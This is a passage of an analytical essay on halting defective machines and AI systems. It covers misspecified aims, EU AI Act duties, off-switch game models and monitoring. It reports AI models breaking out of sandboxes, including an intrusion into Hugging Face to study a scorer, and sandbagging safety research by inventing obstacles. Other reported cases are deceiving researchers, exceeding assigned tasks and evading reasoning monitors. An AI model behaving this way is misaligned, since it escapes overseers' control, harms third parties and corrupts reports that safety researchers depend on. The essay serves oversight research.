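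Someone must also be responsible for the machine after it has stopped. At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco officials objected that moving stalled taxis was not the city's job, and Waymo agreed that the companies relied too much on emergency workers to do it. In one case, according to SFCTA, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city. It clearly had not arranged enough help for a day when many cars needed it at once.

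The underlying mistake is to plan for an average day, because the events that stop one machine often stop its neighbours too, and may disable the telephones and block the roads that rescuers need. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way of emergency crews after an earthquake. Koopman told Insurance Journal (2025) that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. A written plan would be weak proof, since Cruise's staff abandoned the company's crash response plan on the night of a crash because it was "too manually intensive". A drill in which the company halts 500 cars at once and clears a route for a fire truck would be more convincing. European law requires that certain AI systems be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that it leaves open what counts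 as a safe state.

### Pleading dependence

Suppose the hospital dismissed its porters when it bought the robots. Two years later it finds a defect in the robots' detection program, and the manager says she can't halt them because the wards have no other way of getting their medicine. She is to blame for the lack of an alternative, like the manager who sold off her working spares, but it would be cruel to let the patients go without medicine to punish her.

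However, the patients' needs justify running the defective robots only as much as those needs require. If 60 of the robots' 100 daily trips carry medicine and the other 40 carry linen that could wait, the manager can justify only the 60 medicine trips this way. If she can hire porters within six weeks, she can justify those trips for only six weeks, because any shortage of porters after that would be her choice.

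Her argument is also dangerous if hospitals can use it as a general excuse. A hospital that keeps paying a few porters can be told to halt its robots. If another hospital saves those wages and is then allowed to keep running defective robots, it gains twice from its carelessness. The regulator can prevent this without hurting patients by letting the robots carry medicine for six weeks and making the hospital pay for the delay. It might charge the hospital for temporary staff to walk ahead of the robots and require it to compensate anyone the robots injure.

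The manager could fairly object that every useful machine makes people dependent on it. No hospital keeps enough porters to carry every patient upstairs in case the lifts fail. So dependence alone isn't a fault, and demanding a complete substitute for every machine would be unreasonable. The hospital does need a way to meet its patients' urgent needs for as long as a repair is likely to take, but this may require only two trolleys and a list of people to telephone. If even that had been unaffordable, the manager would have a much better defence, but she would also have had a stronger reason to test the robots thoroughly before relying on them.

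A defective machine may stop even if its operators decide to keep it running. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restore the water right away, because the plants need days to recover, and in the meantime people have nothing else to drink. In early September 2026, he notes, a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. Nobody had decided to halt those plants, and people's need for the water couldn't have prevented the shutdown.

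## AI systems whose defect lies in what they pursue

An AI system can be fast, accurate and dependable but still defective, if it brings about something its makers never wanted. This defect is stranger than a worn gear, which makes a robot worse at something its makers built it to do.

An AI system can pursue the wrong thing because engineers train it instead of writing its aims line by line. They repeatedly adjust it so that its behaviour scores better on some measure, but the measure only approximates what they want, and a system can do well on it in ways they didn't foresee. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement by the company behind ChatGPT, defines "reward hacking" as finding ways to get high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome. Here, a system "pursues" something if its behaviour tends to bring that thing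 about even when circumstances change, whether or not the system wants anything.

Suppose the hospital buys a trained program to dispatch its delivery robots. The makers want prompt deliveries that don't get in anybody's way, but in training they reward the program for every crate that arrives on time. The program ends up switching the lifts to the setting that firefighters use, which makes them ignore everyone else's calls. Linen deliveries become more punctual than ever, but a patient on a trolley on the third floor waits eight minutes for a lift.

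### Is a wrong aim a malfunction?

The dispatcher doesn't do what its makers intended, which on most definitions is a large part of malfunctioning. But its behaviour is exactly what its training produced. Nothing has worn out, and every copy the makers sell will take over the lifts in the same way.

A foundry can get into a similar position if its drawing of a gear is correct but its mould is a millimetre too small. Every gear then matches the mould but not the drawing. If the drawing counts as the design, every gear is malfunctioning, whereas if the mould does, none is and the type has a design flaw. The foundry doesn't have to decide which is the design, because it can measure a gear against the drawing and throw the mould away.

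The makers of the dispatcher have no specification as exact as a drawing. They wanted deliveries that don't get in anybody's way, but they never decided whether holding a lift for ten seconds counts as getting in the way. They would obviously have rejected taking a lift from a patient, but for much of the program's other behaviour, there may be no fact about whether it departs from what they intended.

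Franssen's view that types hardly ever malfunction is little help here, because it concerns machines that can't do their job at all. Hospitals buy the dispatcher because it works, yet every copy departs from its makers' intention. The claim that all software failures are design errors also looks weaker for trained systems, because it presupposes that makers have complete control. The makers of trained systems lack that control, and nobody chose the dispatcher's trick with the lifts.

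Perez mentions the case of Volkswagen, whose managers and engineers had its diesel cars programmed to cheat on emissions tests. The cars did what those people intended, so it would be odd to call them malfunctioning. By contrast, a trained system can cheat on a test in much the same way without anyone intending it to.

"Design flaw" is probably the best label for the dispatcher's fault, because a spare copy will be no safer. The label shouldn't imply that anyone intended the fault. But the lack of intent doesn't excuse the makers, who chose the reward and sold the program without finding out what it had learned to do.

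### Good results by bad means

If a hospital wants only punctual linen, and its dispatch program delivers that, the hospital has no function-based reason to withdraw the program. It does have a strong moral reason, because the program keeps the linen on time by using lifts that patients need.

Earlier examples, such as the robot whose faulty sensor made it faster, also had this pattern, but here the two reasons change in a new way as the machine improves. Unlike most broken machines, a system with a wrong aim keeps all of its power to affect the world. If the makers improve the dispatcher's planning, it will deliver linen more reliably and also find more things in the hospital to take over. Letting it run will then do more harm, while the user will have less reason of their own to stop it.

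OpenAI describes a model that could work towards an objective for a long time through repeated attempts. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which the company runs them. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Customers with hard problems pay for this persistence, but it is a danger to whoever owns the systems outside the sandbox.

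In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez quotes a later investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents. OpenAI therefore had a function-based reason to stop the test, since a score that agents get by studying the scorer doesn't measure their ability. Hugging Face had no interest in the score, and its complaint about the intrusion would have been just as valid if the test had produced perfect data.

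A wrong aim can also show up as bad work on only certain tasks. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when its GPT-6 Astra model worked on safety research, it added needless steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes their follow-up experiment, which gave the model matched coding tasks and presented some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capability work. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

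Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that this was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as dubious but didn't openly refuse them. Either way, a customer who uses Astra to build websites would never notice. Only safety researchers have a function-based reason to look for another tool, and they could easily have concluded that the tasks were hard.

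### The stops of 2026

AI companies halted or held back several of their systems in 2026, and their statements show which reasons they were willing to give.

The best-known withdrawal of an AI system had little to do with what the system pursued. On 9 June, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5. This was the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 with added classifiers, which screened requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and passed them to a weaker model. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access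 for everybody. Users got the models back on 1 July.

Anthropic said the suspension was necessary to comply with the order. That is mainly a prudential reason, though people may also have a moral reason to obey the law. The government cited national security, which is a moral reason if the danger was real, because someone might misuse the model to attack people. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the order followed a warning from Amazon that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic and a group of cybersecurity experts replied that less powerful models had the same problem.

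If they were right, withdrawing Fable protected people less than it seemed to, because an attacker could use another model, and it deprived defenders of a good tool in the meantime. The order may still have been right, because Fable might have been more dangerous in an attacker's hands than the alternatives. The government disclosed no specific finding that would let outsiders judge whether it was. Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported method. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

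OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in had more to do with its models' aims. It immediately paused research use of its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored the work piece by piece. In its August statement, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence about how its models behave.

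The company gave two grounds, the break-in and early evidence that Astra, which it had not yet released, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. Such a capability isn't a defect, since Astra could have it and never misuse it. But like the weight of the hospital's robot, it would make any other fault more dangerous.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company paused training again. The earlier models that stopped at the edge of their sandbox would presumably have stopped here too, so the fault lay in the model's behaviour as well as in the test set-up. Correcting the setting alone would therefore not have been enough.

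The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and resumed training on 1 October.

These repairs dealt mostly with containment. OpenAI had said in August that it was also changing its training to discourage deception and exploiting weak rewards. But in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI concedes that it can't yet fully rely on a model's aims to prevent harm during research, and so relies heavily on containment. The hospital does much the same if it runs a doubtful robot only in a locked corridor, which is reasonable as long as the lock holds.

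The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an independent pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier that year found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since corrected all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

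GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company stopping a system because of what it pursued. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI dropped plans to release the model in October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. The company had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. OpenAI describes the decision more mildly, listing the model among those it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

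| Stop | Where the fault lay | Reason stated or reported | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June | Safeguards that users could get round (disputed) | Compliance (Anthropic); national security (the government) | Prudential; moral |
| OpenAI training, August | Agents' behaviour and weak containment | Risk from more capable models | Moral |
| OpenAI training, September | Configuration error and the model's behaviour | Need for stronger security | Moral |
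| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model's behaviour | Deception, acting beyond its task, ignoring instructions | Moral and function-based |

The last column is partly guesswork, because a company whose agents have broken into somebody else's systems also has legal risks to consider and is unlikely to mention them in a safety announcement. Still, only the GPT-6.1 case includes a complaint that a customer might make about the product, and even there a customer who cared only about results might have been very pleased with it.

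OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's safety report, which found that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its aims but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. So OpenAI treated some such faults as grounds for holding a model back but tolerated others in a model it released. That could be defensible, since every system has some faults, but the company would have to explain where it sets the threshold.

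### How often anybody stops a harmful system

In most of these cases a company halted its own system, either before release or with strong encouragement from a government. That seems unusual. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to study how often anything stops an AI system that is doing damage.

The study used a copy of the database from May 2026 with 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

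In 972 cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions (such as a developer withdrawing a product), 58 were agency orders, 41 were court orders, and 34 came from platforms and cloud providers. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off built into the system, which is how most people picture a "kill switch".

The 80% figure concerns whether a system was halted during the harm, not whether it was later withdrawn from use. A security robot at a shopping centre ran into a small child and continued its patrol, and the centre took its robots out of use within days. Perez counts this as no stop, since nothing interrupted the harm while it was happening. People may have withdrawn many other systems afterwards.

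The study found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, somebody could have stopped it but didn't. In the other 632, the means to stop it were missing, which Perez classifies as a lack of legal authority in 506 cases and of technology in 126. But among systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, which matter most here, technology was missing in 30 cases and legal authority in only five.

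Much of the legal figure depends on how deepfakes and similar material are classified. Coders had to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to take it down. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that no program can reliably detect such material would count many of these cases as technical. Perez reports that reclassifying just the 78 cases in which this rule settled a disagreement between coders would lower the legal share from 80% to 68%.

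The use of language models as coders raises a further doubt. The models agreed in 80% of incidents about what stopped the system, but in only 60% about whether a stop was possible. Corrected for chance, their agreement on the second question was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. They can also agree on a wrong answer, because two systems trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the answer in five.

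The database is also biased, because a system that somebody stops before it hurts anyone is less likely to make the news. The true rate of stopping is therefore probably higher than 20%. The study also provides almost no evidence about systems that resist being stopped, since only two of the 1,213 incidents involved one. It provides better evidence that people lack arrangements for stopping ordinary harmful software than it does about whether they could stop a system whose aims are wrong.

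### Duties to correct, suspend and report

The European Union's AI Act supplies some of the missing arrangements, mostly for "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for uses in which mistakes can seriously affect people's safety or rights. Once these rules apply, the makers of such a system must build it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Other duties apply when someone suspects a defect. A maker with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If an organisation has reason to think that using a system according to the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use without undue delay and tell the maker or distributor and the public authority. After a serious incident, it must inform the maker first, then the importer or distributor and the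 authority.

The duty to suspend suits the dispatcher well. It applies even though the program is good at delivering linen and the hospital is using it exactly according to the manual. The hospital needs only "reason to consider" that a risk may exist, a low standard of evidence that fits the halting rule when a missed defect could injure a patient. Another article lets authorities act against a high-risk system that complies with every rule in the Act but is still dangerous, which is a sensible precaution when a system's makers may not know what it has learned.

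Perez criticizes the Act for not giving any public authority the power to press the stop button, and for not saying under what conditions a suspended system may run again. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw the model and fine the company if it refuses, but this controls whether the model is on the market, not whether a particular copy is running. Perez would also have users report serious incidents to the authority and the maker at the same time. This seems right, since the maker has the most to lose from a recall.

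Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained a binding requirement to stop anything. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying a model's development or release, but not for halting a model that is already running.

### Should the system halt itself?

An AI dispatcher makes hundreds of decisions an hour, and a human overseer may be asleep or too slow to intervene. The dispatcher also has at least as much information as anyone about what it is about to do. These are reasons to have it check its own conduct and stop when something is wrong.

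Ordinary machines already test themselves, as when the robot tests its sensor before a shift. This works because the test doesn't depend entirely on the part it is testing. When the defect lies in what a system pursues, the training that produced the wrong aim also shaped the judgement that is supposed to detect it. If an operator asks the dispatcher whether anything is wrong, it may reply that deliveries are on time, which is consistent with everything it has learned.

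An AI system's own report that its aim is sound can be weak evidence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one system in ten has a defective aim, and that 99% of sound systems and 90% of defective ones report that they are sound. Such a report lowers the chance that a system is defective only from 10% to about 9.2%. Suppose also that outside testers, using a different method, detect 80% of defective systems and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. If they find no defect, that result alone lowers the chance from 10% to about 2.3%.

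If the dispatcher reports that it is defective, the chance that it is defective rises from 10% to about 53%. Its warnings can be very informative even if its reassurances are nearly worthless. The hospital should therefore let the dispatcher stop itself when it can do so safely, but should never let it overrule somebody else who wants to stop it.

When an AI system stops work on its own, people still need to check its reasons, because they may be false. GPT-6 Astra, for example, reported obstacles that did not exist. A system that gives up too readily on one kind of work, such as safety research, is not being cautious, and people who accepted its every excuse would do less of that research than they thought.

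### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses a simple model to study whether designers can ensure that a system will let people switch it off. A robot is considering some action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing human control, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

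Suppose the dispatcher is evaluating a short cut through intensive care. The short cut is worth 10 points to the staff if they don't mind it, and -30 if it disturbs the patients. Switching off is worth 0 in either case. The dispatcher estimates an 80% chance that the staff don't mind.

If the dispatcher acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. If it lets the manager decide, and she always judges correctly, she will allow the short cut when it is worth 10 and switch the robots off when it is worth −30. The expected value is then 0.8 × 10, or 8, so by its own figures the dispatcher does better to leave the decision to her. It needs no special rule about obedience, because its uncertainty makes her judgement valuable.

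The result depends on that uncertainty, and on how often the manager makes mistakes:

| Dispatcher's confidence that the short cut is welcome | Act at once | Manager decides, never wrong | Manager decides, wrong one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

If the manager is never wrong, the dispatcher never gains by bypassing her. If she is wrong one time in 20, an uncertain dispatcher still defers to her, but one that is 99% confident does not. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a more general version. The robot never disables its off-switch when the human is fully rational. When the human is fallible, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty is not always enough.

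All managers are fallible, so the argument works only if the dispatcher is uncertain to the right degree. A dispatcher with defective aims may be too confident. Suppose it is 99% confident that the staff welcome such short cuts, but they actually do only 60% of the time. It will correctly calculate from its mistaken confidence that bypassing the manager gains about 0.2 points. In reality, acting at once is worth −6 points on average and letting her decide is worth 5.1, so each bypass leaves the staff about 11 points worse off.

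More information may not correct this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) formalizes the problem by having chance choose among several versions of the game, all known to both players. The robot doesn't know which version it is in, but the true one is always on its list, whereas a real system's list may omit it. Suppose the dispatcher's model of what the staff want includes only speed and noise. The manager presses the stop button because a family is sitting with a dying man in intensive care, and robots shouldn't be trundling past them, however quietly. Nothing in the model explains her decision, so the dispatcher treats it as one of her mistakes. As it learns more about speed and noise, it becomes more confident and less inclined to defer to her about the consideration its model lacks.

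A defender of the approach could say that designers should make the system allow for considerations it hasn't taken into account, and this would help. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* concludes that engineers should not build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty, and raises the question of whether they could give a system initial beliefs that favour deferring to people. But somebody has to decide how much doubt to build in and make sure that training doesn't remove it. The system will bypass the manager if it has too little doubt and need her approval for every crate if it has too much. Designers who could be sure of getting this right could probably have got the system's aim right too.

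Another proposal is to give the stop command absolute priority, so that the system obeys it without calculating how reliable the manager is. Perez describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards can't do this, because the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. Designers would instead have to rank the command above all other objectives. The approach also assumes that the machinery around the system can cope with a sudden stop, but stopping suddenly is a real problem if the robots are in front of an operating theatre. And if engineers try to instil the ranking by training, there is the same doubt about whether it has worked as there is for any other aim.

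A system is safer when it can't affect the means of stopping it. The hospital can disconnect the dispatcher from the lift controls, or keep a switch in the porters' lodge that cuts the robots off from the dispatcher and makes them pull over. Perez suggests delaying certain irreversible actions, such as deleting records or moving money, so that a person has time to cancel them.

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for its own research. Automated monitors watch its models and page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work. The decision is therefore made by people, who are expected to stop if they are unsure. The rule is weakened by its reliance on monitors that include AI systems. If OpenAI trained these in much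 the same way as the models they watch, they may share some of the same faults and fail to alert anyone.
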